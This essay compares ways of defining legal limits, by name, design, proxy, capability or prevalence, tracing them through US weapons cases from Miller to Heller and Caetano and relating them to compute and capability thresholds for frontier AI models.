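# Limits by Name and Limits by Capability: What US Weapons Law Can and Cannot Teach About Thresholds for AI

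## Two ways to limit a dangerous tool: by name and by what it can do

Governments restrict many tools that can do serious harm, such as guns, cars and drugs, and have recently begun to restrict the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. To define which tools a restriction covers, its drafters can list products by name, describe how they are built, or set a limit on what they can do.

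In 1989 the city of Columbus, Ohio, banned "assault weapons" and defined them by listing 46 firearms by manufacturer and model: 34 rifles, three shotguns and nine pistols. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Ohio, struck down the ban in *Springfield Armory, Inc. v. City of Columbus* (1994). The judges pointed out that the ban covered the Colt AR-15 Sporter but let seven other companies go on selling identical rifles. The council had foreseen part of this problem and had also banned other models by the same manufacturer with "slight modifications or enhancements". The judges saw no reasoned way to decide whether, for example, a version that fires twice as fast was only slightly modified. But without that clause a manufacturer could escape the ban by renaming its gun, so they struck down the clause and the list together.

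### Five kinds of limit

The Columbus list is a *named-category limit*, a rule that covers things listed by name or type. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives a simpler example, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign.

Congress put three other kinds of limit into one definition in 2002. Under the United States Code's *Low-speed electric bicycles* (2010), a vehicle counts as a low-speed electric bicycle, and so as a consumer product, only if it has working pedals, a motor of less than 750 watts and a top speed below 20 miles an hour. The pedals are a *design-feature limit*, a rule about a listed physical or technical feature, and a buyer can check for them by looking. The wattage is a *proxy threshold*, a measurable number that stands in for danger, because a stronger motor tends to make a faster machine. The speed is a *capability threshold*, a limit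 based on what a thing can do, or help a person do, in a test.

Congress also fixed the conditions of the speed test. The bicycle runs on the motor alone, on a paved level surface, with a rider who weighs 170 pounds. Otherwise the same bicycle could pass with a heavy rider and fail with a light one. A bicycle can also meet one limit and break the other. A 900-watt cargo bicycle that never exceeds 15 miles an hour breaks the wattage limit, while a light 700-watt bicycle might reach 25 miles an hour and fail only the speed test.

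A *prevalence test* is a rule that depends on how widely people already own or use a thing. American food law includes one in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Eligibility for classification as generally recognized as safe (GRAS)* (2011). If an ingredient was in common use in food before 1 January 1958, experts may recognise it as safe from experience, with less scientific evidence than a new additive would need. For a newer ingredient, they have to rely on scientific procedures. Two equally harmless ingredients can therefore need different evidence because of when people began to eat them.

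Wide use can also count against a product. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts online platforms under closer scrutiny once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites this example in its advice to the governor of California. The food regulator treats a long history of use as evidence of safety, while the platform regulator treats a large number of users as a measure of how many people a failure would reach. A prevalence test therefore depends on a view of what popularity shows, which can't be determined from the number alone.

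### What a limit can get wrong

Any of these limits can cover harmless things and miss dangerous ones. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Schauer traces both to the fact that a rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose, and generalisations have exceptions. A state sets the driving age at sixteen to get responsible drivers, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and plenty of adults drive badly. Similarly, the restaurant's sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, as worded, allows a bear.

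The restaurant's staff could use their judgement to correct both mistakes, but in law the two corrections are not equally easy. An official who lets the guide dog in only declines to use a power, while one who extends the sign to bears penalises someone for something nobody had forbidden. Schauer thinks officials usually claim more authority when they extend a rule than when they decline to apply it, though he adds that this depends on how one weighs wrongful official action against wrongful inaction. If he is right, dangerous things that a criminal law misses will tend to stay legal until the legislature acts again.

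Officials could also skip the generalisation and pursue its purpose directly. Schauer compares a police officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one whose only instruction is to "ensure safe driving". A wise officer with the loose instruction might reach the right result more often, but drivers would learn what the law required only when the officer stopped them. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) likewise distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. Most laws fall somewhere between the two. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when drafted may fit badly in a situation nobody had imagined, which is a particular worry with a technology that changes quickly.

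Besides the two errors, a limit can leave it unclear who is covered. The Supreme Court requires criminal laws to give ordinary people a reasonable opportunity to know what is illegal and to give police and prosecutors standards explicit enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it fails this requirement, as the Columbus list did.

Columbus then tried again without brand names, and lost again in the Sixth Circuit's *Peoples Rights Organization Inc v. City of Columbus* (1998). The new ordinance covered, among other things, any semi-automatic centre-fire rifle that "accepts" a detachable magazine of 20 rounds or more. (A semi-automatic gun reloads itself but fires one shot per trigger pull.) This seems to limit what a rifle can do, but it depends on which magazines exist, because a rifle that takes a small detachable magazine will take a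 large one if somebody makes it. The judges read the ordinance as requiring no knowledge, and called the provision "little more than a trap for the unwary". One of the plaintiffs, Gerald Smolak, owned a hunting rifle with a four-round magazine, the only one he had ever seen for it. If a 20-round version existed anywhere, he would be a criminal even if he didn't know about it.

The city's shotgun rule had a similar fault. It banned semi-automatic shotguns that hold more than six rounds, but shotgun shells come in lengths from 2 to 3½ inches, so the same gun might hold seven short shells and only five long ones. Columbus set a limit without specifying the conditions for measuring it, whereas Congress specified a 170-pound rider in its rule for bicycles.

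Judge Merritt, who had written the 1994 opinion, dissented. He thought the generic definitions had cured the main defect, and that Ohio's courts could deal with most of what remained by requiring proof that the owner knew what he had and by counting only magazines that are readily available for purchase. He had a point about the rifle rule, where a few more words would have spared Smolak. But the general difficulty remains, because reducing either of the two errors or the uncertainty can make another of them worse. Columbus wrote its "slight modifications" clause to stop dangerous guns from slipping past the list, but the wider reach made the law less clear. A city cannot easily jail people on the basis of examples, whereas food regulators have more room to use them because their list is one of permitted things. *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1977), in the Code of Federal Regulations,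 concedes that it is "impracticable to list all substances" that qualify, and gives salt, pepper and vinegar as examples.

### The Second Amendment, holdings and dicta

American lawmakers who restrict guns must also comply with the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which does not constrain rules on bicycles or food. The states ratified the amendment in December 1791. The National Archives' *The Bill of Rights* transcribes its single sentence as "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State ..."

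For a long time the main dispute was whether this right belongs to individuals or only to a militia. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Second Amendment*, the Supreme Court accepted the individual reading in two cases beginning in 2008 and applied it to federal, state and local laws. Courts have also had to decide which weapons the right covers. In 1939, in *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court asked whether a short-barrelled shotgun was part of the "ordinary military equipment", a phrase quoted in Justia's *Second Amendment of the U.S. Constitution*. Since 2008, judges have asked whether a weapon is in common use.

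When a court rules that the Second Amendment does not protect a weapon, legislators may ban it without having to answer a Second Amendment objection, or they may leave it legal. Any ban must still satisfy the rest of the Constitution. In 1998, the Sixth Circuit struck down the Columbus ordinance because due process forbids vague criminal laws, whatever their subject. It did so even though it read the Second Amendment as a collective right that did not bind cities, a reading the Supreme Court has since rejected.

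*The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) explains that in most jurisdictions, a statement of law in a court's opinion is a *holding* only if it was necessary to the outcome of the case. Other statements are *dicta*, which later courts need not follow. Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* compares a holding to a boss's command and dicta to a boss's suggestion. Lawyers often disagree about what "necessary" means, so one side can read a passage as a holding while the other reads it as dicta.

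In practice, judges take the suggestions seriously. Klein and Devins (2013), in *Dicta, Schmicta*, counted how often American courts make meaningful use of the distinction between holdings and dicta. They found about one case in 4,000 in the federal courts of appeals and one in 2,000 in the federal district courts. They also found that lower courts hardly ever refuse to follow a higher court's statement because it is dicta. Still, a legislature that relies on dicta takes a risk. In 1994 the Sixth Circuit remarked that the vagueness in Columbus's ordinance was "not difficult to remedy" and mentioned Cleveland's ordinance as an example of a general definition. Columbus then modeled a new ordinance on Cleveland's. Four years later the same court said that its remark was dicta, meant to illustrate a generic definition, and that it had not approved any particular law.

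### General-purpose AI models, compute and evaluations

A general-purpose AI model is a program that is trained on large amounts of data and can be used in many applications, such as writing, coding and scientific analysis. Bommasani and colleagues call these foundation models, and reserve "frontier models" for the most capable of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union has set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one ten times as high, at 10^26. These thresholds are proxies, like a limit on the wattage of a bicycle's motor.

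An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a piece of software and see whether it finds the security flaws. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the computers, but nobody can evaluate a model before it exists. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that a government can hardly impose duties on how a company trains a model if the company learns only after training that the duties applied.

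Evaluations also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools or further training. A model that finds the flaws has the ability to find them, but if a model fails, it may be weak or the testers may not have tried hard enough, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

Lawmakers have already written compute thresholds into legislation, companies have set capability thresholds in their safety policies, and in June 2026 the US government issued an order against two models by name. American courts and legislatures have faced the corresponding choices for guns since the 1930s. Can rules defined by function govern AI, and does the experience with guns help answer that?

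## United States v. Miller: protection for militarily useful weapons

For almost seventy years, the Supreme Court's fullest account of which weapons the Second Amendment covers was a short opinion about two small-time Oklahoma criminals. On 18 April 1938, state police stopped Jack Miller and Frank Layton outside Siloam Springs, Arkansas, and found a double-barrelled 12-gauge shotgun with a barrel less than 18 inches long. The federal prosecutor said the two men seemed to be preparing for an armed robbery. *The Peculiar Story of United States v. Miller* (Frye, 2008) reconstructs the story from telegrams, court files and local newspapers.

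They had not registered the gun, as the National Firearms Act of 1934 required. Congress had aimed the Act at gangsters, and it covered machine guns, silencers, and rifles and shotguns with barrels under 18 inches. People could still own these weapons if they registered them and paid a $200 tax on each transfer, but a new shotgun cost only about $30. Frye calls the Act a ban disguised as a tax. In 1935, one person in the country paid the transfer tax.

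The trial judge, Heartsill Ragon, dismissed the charge because he thought the Act violated the Second Amendment, and gave no reasons beyond quoting the amendment. Frye suspects that Ragon didn't believe his own ruling and had arranged with the government to send a test case to the Supreme Court. As a congressman, Ragon had supported federal gun control and rejected Second Amendment objections to it. He also refused both defendants' guilty pleas, which would have ended the case. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and Frye's footnotes include a later court's remark that Ragon routinely waited to accept felony pleas until he knew whether the defendant wanted a lawyer.

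The government appealed directly to the Supreme Court. The defendants' lawyer, Paul Gutensohn, telegraphed that he couldn't get money from his clients to attend, and suggested that the justices decide the case on the government's brief. On 30 March 1939 they heard argument only from the government's lawyer. A few days later a farmhand found Miller shot dead beside a creek in Oklahoma. The Court ruled for the government on 15 May.

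### How the Court reasoned

Justice James Clark McReynolds, writing for a unanimous Court, gave his conclusion about the shotgun before most of the history behind it. The argument is easier to follow in a different order.

McReynolds started from the purpose of the Second Amendment. The Constitution lets Congress call out the militia and provide for organising and arming it. He wrote that the amendment's "obvious purpose" was to preserve the militia and make it effective, and that judges must interpret the amendment "with that end in view".

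McReynolds then described the militia of the founding period as all the men physically able to act together for the common defence, "civilians primarily, soldiers on occasion". The authorities expected the men they called out to bring their own weapons, "of the kind in common use at the time". He supported this with old militia laws. New York's 1786 law required a musket or firelock, a bayonet and at least 24 cartridges. Virginia's 1785 law required a clean musket with a barrel three feet eight inches long, though men from the counties west of the Blue Ridge could bring a good rifle instead.

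The remaining question was whether a short-barrelled shotgun had "some reasonable relationship to the preservation or efficiency of a well regulated militia". Nobody had offered evidence that it did. Courts can take judicial notice of a fact, meaning they accept it without evidence, if it is too well known to dispute. But McReynolds did not consider it common knowledge that the gun was part of the "ordinary military equipment" or could help defend the community. The Court therefore could not say that the amendment guaranteed a right to keep the gun.

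The Court had no evidence about shotguns because Ragon had dismissed the case before trial. He had granted the defendants' demurrer, a plea that the charge fails in law even if every fact in it is true. Nobody had yet had a reason to call witnesses, but the Court in effect counted the lack of evidence against the defendants. It reversed the dismissal and sent the case back to Ragon. Layton pleaded guilty in January 1940 and got five years' probation, so no one ever presented the evidence.

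The Court therefore never heard a factual dispute about whether a short shotgun, or any other weapon, is useful to a militia. It also did not need to decide whether Congress could ban a weapon outright, since the Act only taxed certain weapons and required their registration.

### The bowie knife in Tennessee

McReynolds took the phrase "ordinary military equipment" from Judge Green's opinion in the Tennessee case *Aymette vs. The State* (1840). In June 1839, William Aymette searched the town of Pulaski for a man named Hamilton, swearing that he would have "his heart's blood" and occasionally pulling a bowie knife from under his vest. Tennessee had made it a crime to conceal a bowie knife, an "Arkansas tooth-pick", or any weapon resembling either in "form, shape or size". The legislature had named particular products and added a clause to catch near-copies, as the city of Columbus did a century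 and a half later. A jury convicted Aymette, the judge sentenced him to three months in jail and a $200 fine, and he appealed under the state constitution.

That constitution gave free white men a right to keep and bear arms "for their common defence". Green concluded that the right covered weapons "usually employed in civilized warfare", with which citizens could act together against an oppressive government. The right did not cover weapons that would be useless in war and "efficient only in the hands of the robber and the assassin", such as a spear hidden in a cane. He also concluded that citizens had an unqualified right to keep a military weapon, but that the legislature could regulate how they carried it.

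McReynolds borrowed the idea of sorting weapons by their military use. Green had relied heavily on the words "for their common defence", which the Second Amendment lacks, so McReynolds had to rely on the Amendment's opening clause about the militia instead.

McReynolds also borrowed an ambiguity about whether the test is how commonly soldiers carry a weapon or whether its capabilities make it useful in war. These tests can give different answers, because a new rifle might outperform everything in the armoury before any army has bought one. He joined them with an "or", and did not have to choose between them because nobody had shown that the shotgun met either.

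### The weapon, the owner or the evidence

Judges and scholars have disagreed ever since about what the Court was testing. The most natural reading is that it was testing the weapon. McReynolds described militia service at length but never asked whether Miller or Layton had any connection to it. Denning and Reynolds (2002), in *Telling Miller's Tale*, point out that if the right belonged only to states, or to serving militiamen, the Court could have ended the case by ruling that the two men had no standing to claim it.

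In its *Brief for the United States* (1939), the Department of Justice argued that the Second Amendment right existed only for people bearing arms in a militia or a similar body. It also argued that the right covered only military weapons, not "the arsenal of the gangster and the desperado". Justice McReynolds did not address the first argument and adopted part of the second.

Most federal appeals courts nevertheless focused on the gun's owner for decades afterward. Some, including the Sixth Circuit in the second Columbus case, held that the right belonged to the people collectively, as a militia. Others let individuals claim the right if they could connect their gun to militia service. These courts could cite McReynolds's instruction to read the amendment with the militia in view. The Supreme Court rejected their approach in 2008, when it reinterpreted *Miller* as a case about weapons that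 law-abiding citizens don't typically own.

Denning and Reynolds go further and read the decision as resting on a lack of conclusive evidence either way, so the defendants might have won with a better record. Frye disagrees. He thinks the Court ruled, as a matter of law, that the weapons covered by the Act were unsuitable for militia service, whatever military uses someone might find for them.

Frye's best argument concerns machine guns, which plainly had military uses in 1939 and were taxed under the same Act. It would be strange for the Court to uphold one part of a law with a rule that implicitly invalidated another. Denning and Reynolds had already answered a version of this argument by noting that the government itself had proposed the military test without seeing any problem, and that machine guns were not standard issue in 1939. The US Army's standard infantry weapon was the semi-automatic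 M1 Garand rifle.

Judging by the opinion's wording, Denning and Reynolds seem to be right that the Court left the shotgun's status open. "In the absence of any evidence" would be an odd way to begin a ruling that evidence could not change. The remand to Ragon is weaker support for their reading, because the defendants had not been tried and the case had to go back anyway. But if the Court decided so little, it also gave little authority to the idea that a militarily useful weapon is protected. Frye regards that idea as dicta, which makes sense because a court can deny protection to one gun without deciding what would protect another.

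### Commandos and flintlocks

Three years later a federal appeals court considered what would happen if judges applied the test literally. José Cases Velazquez, who had a conviction for a violent crime, took a .38 revolver to a beach club in Puerto Rico and used it against another patron. The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 barred people with such convictions from receiving or transporting guns and ammunition. A revolver may well have military uses, so a literal reading of *Miller* might have given him a defence.

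Judge Woodbury, in *Cases v. United States* (1942), thought the literal reading could not be right. The commando units of the Second World War had found "some sort of military use" for almost any modern lethal weapon. If the amendment protected every such weapon, Congress could regulate only antiques, such as "a flintlock musket or a matchlock harquebus" (an early long gun), and private citizens with no military role could keep machine guns, trench mortars and anti-aircraft guns. Woodbury doubted that the framers had intended this.

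If the aim is to protect weapons that people can safely keep at home, the literal test makes both errors Schauer describes, protecting mortars and excluding flintlocks. But McReynolds had named a different aim, an effective militia, and a militia with mortars is more effective than one without. Green had openly described the purpose in 1840, writing that citizens with military arms could "repel any encroachments upon their rights by those in authority". Given that aim, the test is right to protect the deadliest weapons. Woodbury was really objecting to the aim, or at least to pursuing it with privately owned anti-aircraft guns.

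Woodbury gave up on a general test and decided to take each case on its facts. Nothing suggested that Cases had ever belonged to a military organisation or was preparing for a military career, and he had used the gun "purely and simply on a frolic of his own", so he lost. Woodbury had shifted the question from the weapon to its owner and replaced a rule with a standard, so a gun owner could learn whether the right covered him only by going to court.

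The military test still has defenders, including Curtis (2021), whose *Of Arms and the Militia* gives three replies to Woodbury. The first is that the regular army is the wrong comparison, because the militia are civilians who are not subject to military discipline. The second is that commandos are elite soldiers, while militia members may have no training. The third is that the word "ordinary" already excludes some weapons with a military use, including machine guns.

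The first two replies work well for mortars and anti-aircraft guns, which untrained civilians could hardly use effectively. The third depends on what armies issue, so a weapon can become "ordinary" simply because the Pentagon buys enough of them. A machine gun was not ordinary infantry equipment in 1939, but the US Army later adopted the M16, which can fire automatically, and its standard rifles still belong to that family.

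Curtis, who spent his career defending state laws for New York's attorney general, proposes that legislatures settle the matter themselves by making formal findings about how much training militia members are likely to have, what duties they could perform and which weapons suit those duties. Judges usually defer to such findings, especially on military questions. Curtis wants to regulate semi-automatic rifles and handguns this way, and he returns to the proposal in *Revisiting "Of Arms and the Militia"* (2026).

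Gun owners would at least be able to read the definition in advance. But a constitutional right should limit what legislatures can do, and here the legislature would define which weapons it may not ban. If the courts deferred completely to that definition, the right would protect only the weapons the legislature had already chosen not to ban.

### What would prove military usefulness?

*Miller* partly resembles a capability test, because whether a gun's use "could contribute to the common defense" depends on what the gun can do, not on its name or maker. But a capability threshold also needs a test method and a pass mark, and McReynolds supplied neither. He didn't say how far or how fast a militia gun must shoot, who would be using it, or in what sort of fight. These details matter for a short-barrelled shotgun, which is little use across an open field but could be formidable in a trench.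 Frye notes that some supporters of an individual right point to trench and jungle warfare as the evidence Miller's side never offered.

A recent brief gives an idea of what a full record might look like. In September 2026, the Minnesota Gun Owners Law Center (2026) and two allied groups wrote to the Supreme Court in support of people challenging bans on AR-15s and similar semi-automatic rifles. They presented the AR-15 as the reverse of Miller's shotgun:

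- In 1957 an American general circulated requirements for a rifle weighing less than six pounds that could pierce a steel helmet at 500 yards, and the AR-15 was one company's answer.
- Army evaluators estimated that a squad of five to seven men with AR-15s could equal ten men with the M14, the standard rifle of the day.
- A Pentagon research agency had 1,000 of the rifles tested in combat in Vietnam in 1962, and the defence secretary directed the purchase of 104,000 the following year.

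The Army's testing was much closer to a capability test than anything in the 1939 case, because the Army set requirements and compared the rifle with another in trials. But the testing is less relevant to today's dispute than the groups suggest, because the Army had asked for a rifle that could fire automatically and the civilian versions at issue cannot. The groups answer that armies also issue semi-automatic versions, and that US Army manuals treat semi-automatic fire as the normal way to use the M16.

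Even so, the example bears out Woodbury's worry. Under *Miller*, the best evidence for protecting a gun is that it helps a small group defeat a larger one. Several appeals courts have recently treated the military character of such rifles as a reason to deny them protection, so a trial report that helps the owner under *Miller* hurts him under their approach.

Scholars also dispute the history behind the test. In *Just to Be Safe, Let’s Keep Ignoring What “Arms” Meant in 1791*, Thorlin (2025) argues that the founding-era militia needed military weapons, and that people then regarded hunting and self-defence guns as militarily useless. That supports McReynolds's focus on military use. But Thorlin also finds that communities, states or private groups often provided the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with McReynolds's account of men bringing their own.

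White (2026), in *From Muskets to Machine Guns*, would have courts stop sorting weapons altogether and ask about conduct, much as Woodbury did. He considers the line between military and civilian arms arbitrary, and argues that the old English and American restrictions applied to people who terrorised the public, whatever weapons they carried. But his rule would treat arms for war and arms for personal protection alike, so it keeps the part of *Miller* that troubled Woodbury most.

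### The 18-inch line

Miller and Layton broke a different kind of limit, a minimum shotgun barrel length of 18 inches, which anyone can check with a tape measure without knowing anything about warfare or the owner. The 18-inch line is a proxy threshold, and the statute's wording suggests that the danger behind it is concealment. Just after short rifles and shotguns, the definition covers "any other weapon", apart from pistols and revolvers, that fires a shot by means of an explosive and is "capable of being concealed on the person". A shorter barrel makes a long gun easier to hide, and the congressional committee behind the bill saw no reason for anyone except a law officer to have a sawn-off shotgun.

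Like other proxies, the line covers some fairly harmless things. Before 1934, manufacturers sold short shotguns for protection and for hunting small game, and one company marketed its model to bicyclists. Congress corrected one such error in 1936 by exempting rifles of .22 calibre or smaller with barrels of at least 16 inches.

The Act's larger gap is that it leaves out pistols, which are easier to hide than any shotgun. The original bill covered them until the National Rifle Association and other groups objected. In that version, a minimum barrel length would have stopped people from avoiding the pistol rules by sawing down a rifle, but it makes less sense without those rules. Under the Act, a robber needs to register a shotgun with its barrel cut to 17 inches but not a revolver.

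The congressional committee thought citizens were justified in keeping a pistol for protection. But the government's brief quoted a West Virginia court that had classed pistols with bowie knives and brass knuckles, as weapons of brawlers and desperadoes that fell outside the right to bear arms. A military test and a self-defence test can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same gun.

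McReynolds accepted Congress's 18-inch limit without examining it and asked whether a "shotgun having a barrel of less than eighteen inches in length" had any use to a militia. He therefore treated a 17-inch barrel the same as a 10-inch one, although a soldier would find a 17-inch gun much more like a legal shotgun than like a 10-inch gun. Frye adds that the maker, Stevens, never produced a shotgun with a barrel shorter than 18 inches, so someone had probably sawed this one off. The cut brought the gun under the Act, but Gutensohn would have needed witnesses to show how it affected the gun's military value.

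## Heller and the stun gun case: common use and "dangerous and unusual"

The Supreme Court returned to the Second Amendment in 2008, in a case about ordinary handguns. Dick Heller, a special police officer, carried a handgun on duty at a federal building in Washington, D.C., and wanted to keep one at home as well. The city made it a crime to carry an unregistered firearm and refused to register handguns. It also required residents to keep rifles and shotguns unloaded and either taken apart or fitted with a trigger lock.

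In *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Heller. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to have weapons for self-defence, whether or not they serve in a militia. The Court held that a city cannot ban handguns in the home or stop residents from making a lawful gun there ready for immediate self-defence.

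Scalia wrote much more than he needed to decide a case about one handgun. He said the opinion cast no doubt on "longstanding prohibitions" on gun possession by felons and the mentally ill, on bans in schools and government buildings, or on conditions for gun sales. Nobody had challenged laws of that kind, so these statements are dicta. His remarks about other weapons, including short-barrelled shotguns and M-16 rifles, are also dicta.

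It is harder to say whether "common use" is part of the holding. To strike down the ban, the Court had to conclude that a government may not ban a weapon as common as the handgun. It did not have to conclude that governments may ban uncommon weapons, because Heller was not seeking to own one. Smith (2024), arguing for the gun-rights side in *Dangerous, but not Unusual*, says common use is a binding test for every weapons ban. The holding supports that claim better for common weapons than for uncommon ones.

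### From useful weapons to popular ones

In *Miller*, the Court had asked whether a short-barrelled shotgun was "ordinary military equipment". Scalia agreed that the Court had been testing the weapon and not its owner. But he thought it would be "a startling reading" of the case to conclude that only weapons useful in warfare are protected, because the federal restrictions on machine guns might then be unconstitutional, a point Frye also makes.

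Scalia turned instead to McReynolds's description of militiamen arriving with their own weapons, "of the kind in common use at the time". He quoted an Oregon court's finding that the weapons militiamen used and the weapons people used to defend their homes had once been "one and the same". He therefore read *Miller* to mean only that the amendment does not protect weapons, such as short-barrelled shotguns, that law-abiding people do not typically own for lawful purposes.

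McReynolds had used common use to describe how the old militia got its guns, and Scalia made it the test. The change would hardly have mattered in 1791, when a farmer's musket was both common and useful in battle, but it matters for the M-16, which suits a modern militia but is rare in private hands. Scalia himself wrote that if governments may ban the weapons most useful in military service, people might object that the right no longer has anything to do with the militia.

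Justice Scalia accepted that governments may ban M-16s, and he used history to answer the objection that such bans detach the right from its militia purpose. He reasoned that militiamen had brought the lawful weapons they already kept at home, so the amendment protects weapons of that sort, even if a militia armed with them could no longer fight a modern army. Modern developments, he wrote, "cannot change our interpretation of the right".

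His treatment of the handgun shows the same change. He first listed reasons to prefer one at home, all based on what a handgun can do: it is easy to reach in an emergency, it is hard for an attacker to wrestle away, it can be used by someone who can't lift and aim a long gun, and it leaves one hand free to call the police. He then wrote "whatever the reason" and based his conclusion on the handgun's being Americans' most popular weapon for defending the home. A judge who follows him has to assess only how many people own a weapon and for what purpose, not how well it works.

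Some scholars who support gun rights have criticized this step. In *Heller and Second Amendment Precedent*, Lund (2009) complains that Scalia distorted the holding in *Miller* "beyond all recognition". In *The General-Law Right to Bear Arms*, Baude and Leider (2024) surveyed nineteenth-century cases and treatises and found that even the most restrictive courts treated military rifles and muskets as protected. They connect Scalia's departure from that view to the M-16, which most people consider unsuitable for civilians.

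Scalia's own example, the short-barrelled shotgun, is awkward too. He gave no ownership figures for it, and McReynolds had none. If few law-abiding people have owned one since 1934, the $200 transfer tax is a likely reason.

### The old offence behind the phrase

To support the common-use limit, Scalia cited a "historical tradition of prohibiting the carrying of 'dangerous and unusual weapons'". One of his sources was the 1769 volume of the English judge William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, from which generations of Americans learned law. Blackstone described the crime of "riding or going armed, with dangerous or unusual weapons", which broke the public peace by terrifying people, and linked it to the Statute of Northampton of 1328.

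The crime was an act in public. Baude and Leider point out that a man could keep the same weapon at home without committing it, and could even carry the weapon in public to defend the community or enforce the law. They accuse Scalia of turning a restriction on public carrying into a precedent for banning possession in the home.

In *State v. Huntly* (1843), the North Carolina Supreme Court had to decide what "unusual" meant. Robert Huntly had ridden about armed and threatened to kill a man. The judges rejected as irrelevant the objection that a gun can't be unusual where nearly every man owns one. They said a gun was unusual as something to wear every day, but that anyone could carry one for business or amusement, and only a wicked purpose made carrying one a crime.

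*Brief of Dr. Angus McClellan* (2026) divides the old law into three rules. The first restricted displaying lawful weapons in a frightening way on the wrong occasion, and McClellan traces the word "unusual" to it. The second restricted threatening behaviour with any object, even a pot of scalding water. Only the third let governments ban a type of weapon. His examples include a 1383 statute against the launcegay, a kind of lance, and a 1616 royal proclamation against pocket daggers and pistols. From these he infers that a government could ban a type of weapon only if it had no recognised lawful use and violent criminals characteristically favoured it.

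McClellan wrote in support of the gun owners in the AR-15 cases now before the Supreme Court. He concedes that the evidence for bans by type comes from individual statutes and proclamations rather than legal commentaries, so the two-part rule is his own synthesis. But his account of "unusual" agrees with *Huntly* and with how Baude and Leider describe the offence. The history gives little support to a test that counts owners, although lower courts have to work with Scalia's version of it.

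### Breyer's circle

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the test was circular because the majority was deciding "what regulations are permissible by looking to see what existing regulations permit". If Congress and the states lifted their restrictions on machine guns and people bought them to protect their homes, he wrote, the Court would have to protect machine guns. And if somebody invented a very useful and very dangerous weapon for self-defence, governments would need to ban it immediately, because they would lose the power to do so once it became popular.

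A government may ban a weapon only while it is uncommon. A weapon becomes common only if people can lawfully buy it, which they can do only if the government has not banned it. The right is supposed to restrain legislatures, but its reach depends on what they did earlier. If a legislature bans one weapon the year it appears and ignores another just like it, the Constitution may protect only the second.

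The test also gives legislators and manufacturers a reason to hurry. Legislators who wait for evidence about a new weapon may no longer be able to act on it once they have it, and a manufacturer can gain protection for its product by selling it quickly.

Defenders of the test reply that because the right belongs to the people, its scope should depend on which weapons they lawfully choose. Smith, in *The Third Rails of Second Amendment Jurisprudence*, argues that courts should look at how law-abiding citizens use a weapon, not at how criminals misuse it. Breyer had pointed out that handguns were also armed criminals' favourite weapon, but the majority still protected them. Smith draws a comparison with the internet, which some people use to distribute illegal pornography, but which should not be banned for everyone else on that account. On this view, the purchases of millions of citizens are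 better evidence of what people need for self-defence than a legislator's opinion.

This is a good reason to count lawful owners rather than crimes, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because citizens can lawfully choose only from weapons they are legally allowed to buy. After more than ninety years of federal restrictions, the number of machine guns in private hands is weak evidence of how many people would want one. The reply works much better for handguns. Americans had been buying them legally in most of the country for well over a century, so their popularity reflected what buyers wanted and not just what legislators had left legal.

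### A stun gun in a purse

Jaime Caetano's abusive boyfriend had put her in hospital, and restraining orders had not kept him away. A friend gave her a stun gun, which shocks a person through two metal prongs held against the body. One night the man was waiting outside her workplace. She showed him the stun gun and he left.

In September 2011, police investigating a shoplifting at a supermarket in Ashland, Massachusetts, searched Jaime Caetano's purse with her consent and found a stun gun. They believed her explanation that she carried it for self-defense, but arrested her because Massachusetts banned civilians from having stun guns. The legislature had defined them by their mechanism, as portable devices that direct an electrical "current, impulse, wave or beam" designed to incapacitate, injure or kill.

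The state's highest court upheld her conviction. Justice Spina (2015), in *Commonwealth vs. Jaime Caetano*, noted that she could have applied for a licence to carry a firearm. He thought the legislature had a rational basis for banning the stun gun, even though it is less lethal. A stun gun can deliver repeated shocks without leaving marks, which makes abuse hard to detect, and a ranking of weapons by lethality would not reflect that danger.

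Writing for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, Justice Spina gave three reasons why the Second Amendment did not cover stun guns. The US Supreme Court rejected all three in *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016).

He first took "in common use at the time" to mean the time when the amendment was enacted. The stun gun's inventor filed the first patent almost two centuries later, in 1972, so the weapon did not qualify on that reading. The justices replied that *Heller* extended the right to bearable weapons "that were not in existence at the time of the founding". That remark was arguably dicta in *Heller*, since handguns existed in 1791, but the justices now described it as something the Court "has held" and used it to overturn a judgment.

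Spina's second reason was that stun guns were dangerous and unusual. He considered them dangerous because, unlike hammers or razors, they were designed to hurt people, and unusual because they were "a thoroughly modern invention". The justices answered that this repeated his first reason.

Spina then looked at stun guns through "a contemporary lens" and found nothing in the record to suggest that they were readily adaptable to military use. He wrote that modern handguns were also new, but their basic function had not changed and many were suited to military use. He cited *Aymette*, the Tennessee bowie knife case, for this approach. The Supreme Court replied that *Heller* had rejected the idea that the amendment protects only weapons useful in warfare. A gun owner therefore no longer has to prove that a weapon has a military use, the proof McReynolds had found missing in *Miller*.

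The unsigned opinion is about two pages long, and no justice noted a dissent. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Caetano's Erasure* (2020) calls the opinion "bland" but the case noteworthy, partly because it shows that the Court is willing to correct lower courts' mistakes. The Court vacated the judgment and sent the case back to Massachusetts without deciding whether the Second Amendment protects stun guns or how many people must own a weapon for it to be in common use.

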